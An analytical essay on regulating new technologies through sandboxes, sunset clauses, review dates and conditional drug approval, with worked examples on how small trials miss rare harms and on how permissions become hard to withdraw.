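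The company had given the state a comparison of its software with doctors in 500 urgent care cases, in which the software's treatment matched the doctors' 99.2% of the time. Utah allowed the test, with doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the software may renew prescriptions in that class on its own. The state and the company said they would measure safety, satisfaction, cost, and whether patients got their renewals on time and kept taking their drugs.

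The 99.2% agreement rate across 500 cases is weaker evidence than it appears. The software and the doctors disagreed in four cases, which is consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 1.8%. Urgent care is also a different task from renewing a drug that a patient already takes. Renewal is probably easier in most cases, but the main danger is a change in the patient, such as failing kidneys or a new drug that interacts with the old one.

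The 250 reviews test the right task and are a reasonable check for common mistakes. If doctors find no mistakes, the rule of three puts the mistake rate for that class of drug below 1.2%. But if the software made a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78% chance that the first 250 contained none. Doctors would have to review 3,000 renewals without finding such a mistake to rule out a rate that high. The later monitoring therefore has to find the rare mistakes, which it can do only if someone connects a patient's illness with a renewal several weeks earlier.

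A set number of reviews is still a better basis for relaxing supervision than a set number of weeks, because doctors then keep checking a drug's renewals for longer if few patients use the service for it. Withdrawing the service should also be easy at first, since the state can end the agreement and patients can go back to their doctors. It would become harder if clinics stopped employing people to handle renewals.

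### What firms gained and what regulators learned

The best evidence on sandbox results is about fundraising. The economist Giulio Cornelli and three co-authors found that after firms entered the FCA's sandbox, they raised about 15% more capital than comparable firms that had not entered, and their chance of raising any capital rose by about half. Firms in the sandbox were also more likely to survive and to take out patents.

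The FCA chooses promising firms, which would probably do well anyway. Cornelli and colleagues therefore compared firms that entered early with firms that the FCA accepted later, and got similar results, so the effect on funding is probably real. The researchers think investors learned more about the firms and worried less about regulation. Both explanations could hold even if the products were not good for customers, since an investor may reasonably put money into a firm because the regulator seems unlikely to close it.

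It is much harder to say what regulators learned. In its first two rounds, the FCA received 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 tests went ahead. About 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first round moved towards a wider launch. The FCA may have selected good products and the tests may have improved them, or the tests may have been too small or too short to reveal a reason to stop. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing how many customers were later harmed by products that went through the sandbox with how many were harmed by similar products that did not go through it.

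A regulator can reject a sandbox application because the product is dangerous, but also because it is not new or because the firm could test it without help. The number of rejected applications therefore doesn't show how many harmful products a sandbox has kept off the market.

In Utah, for example, what a regulator learned led to stricter rules. The state's AI office studied mental health chatbots first, and in 2025 the state passed a law that requires such chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what companies can do with users' data. The office learned from experts and companies as well as from tests, so the sandbox agreements were only partly responsible for the law.

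The AI Act's sandboxes can't yet add much evidence. Each EU country must have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027, a year later than first planned. The Commission consulted on the detailed rules until 30 December 2025 (CADE, *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*), and the EU's data protection supervisor was still commenting on a draft in March 2026 (EDPS, 2026). CybeRights (2026) argues in a policy note that the sandboxes will deliver the promised regulatory benefits only if authorities deliberately design them for learning. The FCA scheme's record supports this. Firms have their own reasons to record funding and sales, but nobody will record what a regulator got wrong unless the scheme requires it.

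### The charge of deregulation

Supporters of sandboxes argue that many rules do not fit new products. A law written before software could check a prescription may leave patients waiting for a doctor who adds nothing to the decision. Regulators can suspend such a law for a few hundred people and observe the results instead of arguing about it for years. Small firms benefit most because they can't afford lawyers to tell them how an unclear rule applies.

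Critics see sandboxes as a way to remove protections without a public decision, and the SANDBOX Act is the most open to this objection. Under the bill, a federal agency would have 90 days to consider a request to waive one of its rules, and the White House office could treat a missed deadline as consent. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the same office, which could overrule the agency. The office would also tell Congress which of the waived rules to amend or repeal. Consumer groups such as Public Citizen opposed the bill because they thought it would let companies experiment on the public.

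The bill would require companies to describe the risks and report harm, and its supporters could add that Congress would have the final say on any permanent change. That is a fair answer to the complaint about democracy, but the trial could still produce misleading evidence. Suppose a rule prevents a harm that would otherwise affect 1 in 10,000 users. If officials suspend it for 1,000 users, there is a 90% chance that none of them is harmed, while the company saves money from the first day. The rule would then look useless, and if Congress repealed it and ten million people used the product, about 1,000 of them would suffer the harm.

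Small tests are therefore biased against rules that prevent rare or late harms, even when everyone involved is honest. Officials can correct for this by stating before the test how rare a harm it could detect, and by leaving rules aimed at rarer harms unchanged. They could also count a sandbox as successful when it leads them to refuse a product or tighten a rule, since staff have little reason to do either if the scheme reports only how many firms it helped.

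Advisory sandboxes are less open to the charge of favouring the firms inside them, because the rules stay in force. But they can still give those firms an advantage. A company can advertise that it worked with the regulator, and an official who has spent a year helping to develop a product may find it hard to reject it.

### The EU recommendation of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Council announced that EU countries had agreed common principles for sandboxes in a non-binding recommendation. According to Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law, the Commission had proposed it in September as a shared framework for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, so it does not replace the AI Act's sandboxes. The stated purpose is for firms to learn how rules apply and for authorities to learn which rules may need review.

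The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) describes a Council recommendation on regulatory sandboxes. Countries may allow temporary exemptions from particular legal requirements. They should set clear conditions for entry, which could cover eligibility, liability, confidential information and an exit strategy, and have procedures to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm. The Council also encourages cross-border sandboxes, and the recommendation includes guidance on collecting and analysing the results.

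The guidance on results is a useful addition because existing schemes have recorded so little. The procedures for ending experiments are also useful, although countries will have to decide for themselves what counts as failure. The "exit strategy" here is a plan for putting the product on the market after testing, whereas for the FCA an exit plan is mainly a way to shut the test down. A firm should have both, and the shutdown plan needs to come first because shutting down becomes harder as the number of users grows.

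In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) reads the Commission's proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, and thinks it could support a shared European culture of innovation. Whether simplification weakens protection will depend largely on whether authorities use sandbox results to keep good rules as well as to drop bad ones.

### Use outside the sandbox

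A sandbox limits what one firm may do, but the technology can still spread among everyone else. The Council's 2020 definition has this weakness because a test in a limited part of a sector leaves the rest of the sector unchanged.

Suppose a regulator runs a one-year test of one company's AI system for writing medical notes in three hospitals. Other companies sell similar systems that already comply with the law or fall outside it. If 2% of hospitals use such a system when the test begins and the share doubles every six months, 8% will use one when the test ends. If the regulator extends the test by a year, the share will reach 32%. The regulator can still quickly withdraw the tested product from the three hospitals. But if the test reveals a harm common to all such systems, withdrawing them would affect nearly a third of the country's hospitals, some of which will have laid off their typists.

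The regulator should therefore set its deadline by how fast the whole market is growing, even if the law allows a longer test. A sandbox alone can't slow adoption at hospitals outside the test, but the regulator could also collect data from them, which would give it far more observations than the three hospitals in the test can.

A firm can look for the EU country with the most lenient sandbox and, once its product passes the required assessment, sell it in all 27 member states. An American company that fails to get a waiver in one state can try another. Countries that refuse a product may still face its effects if it is software that works over the internet or that anyone can copy.

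Britain's trial of herbicide-tolerant crops did not have this problem, because the whole industry had agreed to delay commercial planting until the trial ended. Regulators could ask for a similar agreement before they open a sandbox for a technology that will soon be hard to withdraw, or legislators could cap every firm's use of it until the test is over. Either would be much harder to get than one firm's consent to a test plan, since the firms that expect to win the market have the most to lose from waiting.

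## Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law or permission expire unless someone renews it. Legislators can use one to set a time limit that applies to everyone, whereas a regulatory sandbox binds only the firms inside it. Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that a law with a sunset clause formally differs from a permanent one only in what happens if the legislature does nothing, because a legislature can always repeal a permanent law or extend a temporary one.

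This difference is large because blocking a law is much easier than passing one. In the United States, a bill normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president. Suppose that each of them, independently, has an even chance of favouring a technology. A bill to renew an expiring permission would then pass one time in eight, and so would a bill to repeal a permanent one. The technology would therefore stay legal one time in eight if the permission expired, and seven times in eight if it was permanent. Elbridge Gerry warned in the First Congress that the president or a single house could block the repeal of a law that had no expiry date.

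### Ending a permission or ending a restriction

A sunset clause can end a permission, so that people have to stop doing something, or a restriction, so that they may start. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years. The ban lapsed in 2004, although some members had proposed making it permanent. Supporters needed to win a vote to keep the ban, so opponents could let it expire by preventing a vote.

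A sunset clause has opposite effects on a spreading technology depending on whether it ends a permission or a restriction. Suppose 1,000 shops use face recognition, the number would double every year without a limit, and a law on the subject expires after three years. If the law is a permission, 8,000 shops will be using the technology on the expiry date, and all of them must stop unless the legislature acts. If the law is a cap of 1,000 shops, there will still be 1,000 on that date, but 8,000 three years later if the legislature does nothing. Supporters of the cap must win a vote to renew it before it expires, or the technology will start spreading again towards the point where it can't be withdrawn.

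An expiry date on a permission is also less powerful than it looks. By the third year, 8,000 shops have a reason to lobby for renewal, instead of 1,000. And expiry only makes further use illegal. Inspectors can check cameras in shops, but they can't recall copied software or breeding insects, so after that date the law can do little except punish those who keep using the technology.

### The case for temporary laws

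Gersen's main argument is that legislators know more at the second vote than at the first. Alexander Hamilton made a similar case for the rule in the US constitution that limits military funding to two years at a time. Congress would have to reconsider the army regularly and vote publicly, and the opposition could raise the alarm. Gersen thinks temporary laws especially suit newly recognised risks. People often overestimate a danger just after an attack or accident, and an expiry date postpones the long-term commitment until they have calmed down.

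He also expects lobbyists to be more honest when they know they will have to return for renewal. A company that hides a problem to get a three-year permission risks being refused renewal. Start-up investors use the same method when they pay in stages and keep the right to stop.

Temporary laws also make compromise easier, since opponents may accept a law for three years that they would never accept permanently. This is an advantage for most policies, but it can be a bad bargain for opponents of a spreading technology. They give up their best chance to block it, while it has few users, and get another chance only after it has many.

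The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás distinguishes ordinary sunset clauses from experimental laws. An experimental law applies for a limited time, often to a limited area or group, and legislators evaluate the results before deciding whether to extend it to everyone. This is much closer to a trial than a sunset clause alone, which sets a date for a decision without requiring anyone to collect evidence for it.

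### Objections

Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. She also doubts that they restrain spending, because lawmakers can get around the budget rules meant to make them count the full cost. Gersen partly agrees, conceding that legislators may examine a law less carefully because it is temporary, and that better information may then not help them. He also thinks temporary laws are a poor choice when the first decision was probably right, because supporters have to fight for it again.

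Critics also complain that each expiry date sets off a new round of lobbying. Gersen answers that permanent laws attract lobbying too, spread over more years. Opponents of a three-year law seldom seek its repeal in the second year, because they can wait for it to expire, so it is unclear which kind of law takes more lobbying effort overall. He adds that people affected by a ten-year law will at first behave as if it were permanent. A distant expiry date therefore does little to discourage people from building businesses around a technology.

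Investors dislike the uncertainty that a sunset clause creates. Suppose a firm can spend $10 million on equipment that earns $2 million a year for ten years, but the permission to use it expires after three. Ignoring interest, the investment breaks even on average if the chance of renewal is about 29%. Most firms would expect better odds than that and go ahead. If some hold back, there will be less equipment to remove and fewer jobs to defend, which helps to keep withdrawal possible for longer. For a technology that is hard to withdraw, deterring some investment is therefore partly an advantage, provided that enough firms still take part to produce evidence.

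According to The Regulatory Review's *Reinvigorating Congressional Reauthorization*, Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker would make major US statutes temporary so that Congress has to revisit them, because agencies now apply old laws to problems their drafters did not foresee. The risk is that the gridlock that stops Congress from updating laws will also stop it from renewing good ones.

### How often legislatures let laws expire

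The best counts of sunset outcomes come from American states, which began adopting general sunset laws in 1976. These laws make regulatory boards and some statutes expire unless the legislature renews them, typically every four to twelve years. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) covers 505 reviews in 11 states, most of them between 2005 and 2014. The legislatures renewed 401 boards or statutes and ended 104, or 21%. Ohio accounts for 79 of those endings because it reviews many small boards and ad hoc committees. The other ten states ended only about 11%, and four of them ended none.

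In a sample of 15 reviews that Baugus and Bose call nonscientific, legislatures renewed five boards or statutes with no significant changes, renewed seven with significant changes or recommendations, abolished two and put off a decision on one. In practice, a sunset review is more likely to change the terms of a permission than to end it.

It is harder to tell whether the reviews made a difference. Baugus and Bose cite an estimate that Texas saved $27 for every dollar it spent on them. But they also cite a comparison of state budgets that found no significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. An earlier critic, Guido Calabresi, thought legislatures had abolished only trivial regulations that they would probably have repealed anyway.

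These figures are at best a rough guide for technologies. A service with millions of users has many more defenders than a board that licenses a small profession, so legislatures would probably end such a service less often. Anyone planning a trial should expect that the permission will rarely lapse, even if the results are poor.

### American surveillance powers

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave investigators new powers in the USA PATRIOT Act and made some of them temporary. Section 215 let investigators demand "any tangible thing" relevant to an investigation of terrorism or espionage. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) traces what happened to this power and two related ones.

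| Due to expire | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2005 | Extended them briefly, then renewed them with changes until the end of 2009 |
| 31 December 2009 | Extended them to 28 February 2010 |
| 28 February 2010 | Extended them to 28 February 2011 |
| 28 February 2011 | Extended them to 27 May 2011 |
| 27 May 2011 | Extended them to 1 June 2015 |
| 1 June 2015 | Let them lapse for a day, then renewed them with new limits until 15 December 2019 |
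| 15 December 2019 | Extended them to 15 March 2020 |
| 15 March 2020 | Let them lapse |

The limits of 2015 were the most important change. They followed press reports in 2013, based on Edward Snowden's leaks, that the National Security Agency was using Section 215 to collect telephone records in bulk. Congress had already extended the power at least six times by then, and none of those renewals had brought the practice to public attention. The expiry date gave reformers an opportunity to use the leaked information.

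Although the powers lapsed in 2020, investigators may still use them in investigations that began before the expiry date, or for offences that took place before it.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies, without a separate court order for each target. Congress enacted it in 2008 with an expiry date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), every renewal has set a new date, and Congress has generally used the renewals to amend the law.

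The 2024 renewal of FISA Section 702 lasted only two years and made 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026). One dispute is about how often the FBI searches the collected data for Americans. By the FBI's own count, cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The renewal may have helped reduce searches, but it largely wrote into law approval procedures that the FBI already had. CyberScoop reports that supporters and critics disagree about how to interpret these numbers.

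Congress extended Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) from 20 April 2026 to 30 April, the date given in Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*, and then to 12 June. That day, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* that a House vote had failed and the law was about to expire for the first time. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) attributes the failure to members of both parties. Many Democrats had withdrawn their support after President Trump chose a loyalist housing official to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. The law therefore lapsed at least partly because of a dispute over an appointment, so the lapse is weak evidence of how well the law worked.

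Collection under Section 702 continued after the law expired. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders and instructions to companies stay in force until their own expiry dates. A special court reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March 2026, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law's expiry. Companies must still comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse.

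In November, intelligence chiefs and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before newly elected members arrive. Others hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026) announced a letter against this plan from 27 groups, many of which want the FBI to get a warrant before it searches for information about Americans. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled the question.

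The groups have a good point about procedure, whatever one thinks of the surveillance. A sunset clause works because supporters have to win a vote on renewing the permission. If they put the renewal into the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass, a member can reject it only by voting against the whole bill, and the permission in effect continues by default again.

### France's video surveillance trial

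In 2023, ahead of the Paris Olympics, France's parliament allowed the police and transport operators to run software on live security camera images on a trial basis. The software alerts staff to events such as a crowd surge or an abandoned bag, and the law did not allow facial recognition. The permission was due to expire on 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games, and a committee had to evaluate the results.

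*Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by La Quadrature du Net, a French campaign group that opposes the software, recounts what followed. The evaluation committee criticised the software's effectiveness and usefulness. A first attempt to extend the trial failed in April 2025, when France's Constitutional Council ruled that the extension did not belong in a bill on transport security. Parliament later renewed the trial until 2027, citing the 2030 Winter Olympics. In the summer of 2026, the RIPOST security law extended it to 2030.

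That law also widened the trial. At first the police could use the software only at events such as football matches and concerts. They can now also use it around buildings and public places that are especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence. A single authorisation can now last three months instead of a few weeks, and officials can renew it for as long as the threat continues.

La Quadrature du Net, which opposes the software, calls this a strategy of small steps that makes it permanent without a real public debate. Mixed results can be a reason to keep testing, and if the software had improved since the Olympics, another year on the same terms with a new evaluation would have been easy to defend. A wider and longer trial is much harder to defend after a critical evaluation. A trial planned for less than two years is now due to end about seven years after it began.

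In September 2026 the ministry had not yet listed the buildings that the new rules cover, and La Quadrature du Net did not know whether the evaluation committee would continue. The police can still switch the software off in a day. How long withdrawal remains possible depends on politics, and each extension gives the police and their suppliers more reason to defend the system.

### Expiry dates and postponements in AI law

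Lawmakers have begun to put time limits into AI laws, but these limits do not always apply to the technology. Utah's AI act of 2024 required some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI. The act was due to expire in May 2025, but the legislature extended it to July 2027. If it had expired, businesses could have kept using AI without the act's disclosure requirement.

In 2025, members of Congress proposed to stop states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. If the use of AI doubled every two years, it would be 32 times as high by the time the states got their powers back, even though supporters could call the ban temporary. By Gersen's reasoning, companies would also have spent most of that decade acting as if the ban were permanent.

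The European Union's AI Act mostly relies on reviews instead of expiry dates. The European Commission must evaluate the Act periodically and may propose changes, but the rules stay in force if nobody acts on the findings.

The EU did postpone some of the Act's most important duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, describes the change, which the European Parliament adopted in June 2026. Duties for AI on the Act's list of sensitive uses will start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for high-risk AI built into products as a safety component will start in August 2028 instead of August 2027. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of companies, complains that the EU has only given itself more time without fixing the rules.

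The Commission argued for a delay because companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. That is reasonable, and other laws, including those on data protection and discrimination, still apply in the meantime. But delaying the duties did not slow the technology. If the number of high-risk systems in use doubles every year, a 16-month delay means about 2.5 times as many will be in use when the duties begin.

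The Act's transitional rule exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, until their makers significantly change the design. A later start therefore exempts more systems, and employers and banks may use some of them for years. The EU could have limited this by postponing the duties but keeping the original cut-off date for the exemption.

### Drafting an expiry date

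Legislators usually set sunset clauses to expire after a round number of years. If a technology cannot be withdrawn after a certain date, they should work back from that date and make the permission expire while there is still time to decide on withdrawal and carry it out, allowing for the delays that follow most expiry dates.

Suppose the reversal window for a technology closes between month 36 and month 48, and removing the technology takes six months. Taking the earlier date, the last useful decision date is month 30. If existing authorisations can run for a year after the law expires, as with Section 702, the permission has to expire by month 18. Legislators may also pass a short extension while they argue. Allowing two months for that moves the expiry date to month 16, which may be too early for the trial to produce enough evidence. The easiest remedy is to make every authorisation end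 on the same day as the permission, which moves the expiry date to month 28.

The clause should also specify what evidence a renewal requires. It can name the harms to measure, the body that will measure them, and a date for publishing the results some months before the vote. In France the evaluation took place, but a critical report had no legal effect. Legislators can't fully solve this, because a later parliament can drop any earlier condition. They can do more when an agency grants the renewals, because a statute can forbid the agency to renew a permission unless the results meet a stated standard, much as drug regulators can make a conditional approval depend on further studies. The statute can also forbid the agency to widen a permission and extend it at the same time.

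A fixed expiry date is usually a mistake for a restriction, because companies that want the restriction to end benefit from every delay in the research. Keeping the restriction until the trial results are reported and the legislature has voted is safer. If a compromise requires a date, the law can replace the restriction with a looser cap on that date, so that the whole market does not open at once if the legislature fails to vote in time.

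The money for withdrawal should also be set aside before the permission expires. Suppose it costs €500 to remove the face recognition system from a shop. A fund of €500,000 would cover the first 1,000 shops, but only an eighth of the 8,000 that use the system three years later. If each shop instead pays a €500 deposit at installation, the fund grows with the number of users, and the cost of removal need not be a reason to renew the permission.

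## Review dates and rules for stopping

A *reassessment point* is a date or event at which people must review an ongoing use against stated criteria. Unlike a sunset clause, it doesn't end the permission if nobody acts, so the review can easily become a formality. A hospital can promise to review a new scheduling system after a year, hold the meeting, hear that the vendor is working on the problems, and keep using it.

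A review binds people only if they settle five things beforehand. They need to write down the criteria, such as withdrawing the system if it causes more than one missed urgent appointment per 1,000, and make sure the reviewer can get the data without the developer's consent. They also need to state what happens if the evidence is missing. Normally, use should then stop or at least stop growing, because otherwise a developer with bad results does best by reporting nothing. Finally, they need to give the reviewer the authority to stop use, not only to advise, and pay for the withdrawal plan in advance.

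### Dates, numbers and events

Most organisers set reviews by date, because dates are easy to plan for. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, withdrawal becomes infeasible at 10,000, and deciding on withdrawal and carrying it out takes six months in total. The organisers expect the number of users to double every year, so they schedule a review for month 24, when they expect 4,000.

| Users double every | Users at the month 24 review | Reversal window closes | Time left once there are 4,000 users |
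|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (forecast) | 4,000 | Month 40 | 16 months |
| 6 months | 16,000 | Month 20 | 8 months |
| 3 months | 256,000 | Month 10 | 4 months |

If users double every six months, the review takes place four months after the window has closed. A review at 4,000 users would have taken place in month 12, with eight months left. At the fastest rate even that is too late, and the organisers would have to hold the review at 2,500 users. To find the right number, they can estimate the factor by which the number of users would grow while they decide and withdraw, assuming the fastest growth they find plausible, and divide the largest number of users at which withdrawal is still feasible by that factor.

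A review that depends on reaching a certain number of users may never happen. A service that stays at 3,000 users, below the threshold, would go unreviewed however much it harmed them. Reviews can also follow an event, such as a death, a leak of the software or the closure of the last supplier of the old system. These reviews can catch problems before the next scheduled one, but only if someone notices the event and reports it. Organisers can set a date, a user threshold and a list of events, and hold the review at whichever comes first.

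### Early approval in return for later trials

Medicine has the longest record of reviews like these. In 1992, in response to the AIDS epidemic, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created accelerated approval for drugs for serious diseases. A company can get this approval by showing an effect on an early indicator, such as tumour shrinkage, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or better. The FDA approves each use of a drug separately, so it can withdraw approval for one use and leave the others in place.

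The European Union has offered conditional marketing authorisation since 2006, and *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines* counts 89 such authorisations by the end of 2023. To qualify, the developer must be likely to supply full data in good time. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* explains that a European authorisation lasts one year and must be renewed every year until the data are in, while an American approval continues by default until someone withdraws it.

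Early access to cancer drugs has extended many patients' lives, though unevenly. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers about 179,000 patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, who received cancer drugs under accelerated approvals granted from 2012 to 2020. It estimates that these patients gained about 76,000 years of life in total. Three approvals account for 68% of the gain. Fewer than half the patients received a drug that extends survival, and 17% received one for a use that the FDA or the company later withdrew.

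### Late trials

*Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) examined trials for drugs approved between 2012 and 2021. The FDA had given companies a median of 3.5 years to finish. Of the 100 trials that companies had completed or should have completed by September 2021, 54 were late.

In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the US health department's inspector general found a lower share of late trials. Of the 278 approvals granted by the end of 2021, 104 still had unfinished trials, and 35 of those had missed their original date. The 104 exclude trials that companies had finished late, which made up half of the late trials in Deshmukh and colleagues' study, and include trials that were not yet due.

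Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), who work for the drug company Amgen, give the most favorable account of the record in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. They examined the 30 approvals that had waited more than 3.2 years for confirmation and classed 22 as on time, but 12 of those were on time only because the FDA had agreed to new dates. Some of the reasons for the new dates were good, such as the pandemic, but a deadline is a weak constraint if the developer can renegotiate it.

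A late confirmatory trial is some evidence that a drug is less beneficial. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports that these trials tended to finish soonest for the most beneficial drugs, and concludes that delay should make patients and doctors cautious. This supports stopping by default when evidence is missing, though an excellent drug can also have a late trial.

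### Confirmed, withdrawn or still waiting

The table compares outcomes for cancer drugs reported in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* by Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues (2025) and *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* by Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026).

| | US approvals 1992–2022, by August 2024 | EU authorisations 2017–2022, by March 2025 |
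|---|---|---|
| Total | 167 | 26 |
| Confirmed | 102 (61%) | 10 (38%) |
| Withdrawn | 31 (19%) | 2 (8%) |
| Still undecided | 34 (20%) | 14 (54%) |

More of the European drugs are undecided partly because they are newer. Even so, four of the 14 had passed the last deadline in their original conditions. One was trastuzumab deruxtecan, a breast cancer drug that later trials showed to extend survival. Regulators can keep renewing an authorisation, so annual renewal doesn't guarantee a prompt decision. But it can lead to one, as it did in 2023, when the European regulator recommended against renewing the myeloma drug belantamab mafodotin about three years after its authorisation and before its last deadline.

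In the United States, the median time to confirmation was 3.1 years and the median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years. Withdrawal took 7.3 years if the confirmatory trial had not started when the FDA approved the drug. These figures are based on only 31 withdrawals, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but some delay is to be expected, partly because fewer patients join a trial once they can get the drug from their own doctor (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, 2026).

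Withdrawals seem to have become faster. Beakes-Read and colleagues give a median time to withdrawal of 10.4 years for drugs approved in the programme's first decade and 3.5 years for those approved from 2012 to 2021. Part of this drop is only apparent, because by 2021 a drug approved in 2015 could not have spent ten years on the market before being withdrawn. Slow cases still occur. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that the FDA withdrew approval for this use on 30 September 2026, after a trial failed to show longer survival. The agency had approved it six years earlier.

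### What Congress changed in 2022

Since the reform of late 2022, the FDA has had to set the conditions for a confirmatory trial, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date, by the day it approves the drug. It may also require the trial to be under way before approval. Companies must report progress about every 180 days instead of once a year. FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024) lists four grounds for a faster withdrawal: the company neglects the trial, the trial fails to confirm the benefit, other evidence indicates that the drug is not shown to be safe or effective, or the company promotes the drug misleadingly.

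The company still gets notice, a chance to appeal in writing, and a meeting with the agency head or a delegate. The public can also comment. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* points out that Congress set no deadlines for these steps.

Companies have formally contested a withdrawal only three times, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. Before the reform, the FDA took 11 months to withdraw Avastin for breast cancer and 30 months to withdraw Makena, a drug against premature birth. After the reform, it took seven months to withdraw the myeloma drug Pepaxto. The shorter time is weak evidence that the reform worked, because Avastin's withdrawal took only four months longer under the old rules, and Pepaxto's maker had already stopped selling it in the United States.

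The reform has not ended late trials either. By August 2025, companies had missed the deadline for 18 of the 67 US cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*. Some of these drugs were approved before the new rules. In *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, Hilzenrath (2026) found that many other FDA-ordered studies were behind schedule or overdue.

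A more thorough remedy is to plan one trial for both conditional and full approval. *A Statistical Concept for Conditional Marketing Authorisation* proposes that regulators base the first on the trial's intermediate outcome and the second on its final one. The patients would already have enrolled when the drug went on sale, though some in the comparison group might then switch to it.

### Approval with research, or only in research

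Sometimes it is better to use a treatment only in research until the evidence has been gathered. Claxton, Palmer and Longworth (2011), in *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs*, developed a framework for making this choice in Britain's health service. The four options are to approve the treatment, approve it with research, allow it only in research, or reject it.

The first step is to assess whether the treatment is expected to be worth its cost. Even if it is, approval may be wrong in two situations that Claxton (2012) identifies.

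One reason to delay approving a treatment is that approval would make research on it impossible. Suppose a treatment has a 60% chance of adding a year to each patient's life and a 40% chance of taking a year away. Approving it now for this year's 1,000 patients and the 20,000 who will follow adds an expected 4,200 years of life. Restricting it to a one-year study, then approving it only if it works, adds an expected total of about 12,000. The 1,000 patients who wait lose an expected 200 years, but later patients avoid the treatment if the study shows that it shortens lives.

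In the other situation, approval commits money that nobody can recover, for example on equipment or training. Suppose a scanner costs £20 million and has no resale value, and a better method will replace it in ten years. The scanner has a 60% chance of bringing benefits worth £5 million a year and a 40% chance of bringing none. A two-year study will show which. The example leaves out interest, running costs and the cost of the study to keep the sums simple.

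| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Buy now and study it in use | 0.6 × £50m − £20m = £10m |
| Study it first, then buy if it works | 0.6 × (£40m − £20m) = £12m |
| Buy now, with a full refund if it fails | 0.6 × (£50m − £20m) = £18m |

The health service should therefore wait, even though it could do the same research after buying the scanner. If the supplier offers a refund, the service should buy at once. The calculation resembles the earlier argument about option value, but here the scanner is easy to switch off and only the spending is irreversible. Irrecoverable costs can also arise without equipment, when a treatment costs a lot at the start and benefits patients only years later.

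When a technology can be withdrawn only until a certain date, organisers can treat the damage that would remain after withdrawal as another loss they could not recover. They should also ask whether they could still run a comparison after deployment, because if everyone has the technology, there will be no group without it.

### Independent monitors

Many clinical trials have a small monitoring board of doctors and statisticians who do not work for the company testing the treatment. At planned interim analyses, the board sees the results for each treatment group, while the company and the investigators do not. It can recommend stopping the trial if the treatment is harmful, if it clearly works, or if the trial no longer has a realistic chance of showing a benefit. This comes close to a binding review because the board has written rules and its own access to the data, but the company usually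 makes the final decision.

The board protects only the trial's participants. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that patients taking the same drug on prescription at the same time have no such safeguard. A regulator could narrow this gap by requiring the board to report serious harms to it directly.

Boards set strict thresholds for stopping on favourable results because they check the results repeatedly. But stopping early can also exaggerate the benefit of a drug that does work. Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 20% to 16%, and the board looks after 200 patients in each group. To pass an ordinary significance test, the observed difference has to be at least 7.5 percentage points, which has about an 18% chance of happening. If the board stops the trial then, doctors will believe the drug is almost twice as good as it is. A much stricter test, requiring a difference of 11.5 points, would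 stop the trial at this stage only about 2.5% of the time, but the estimate would then be nearly three times the true effect.

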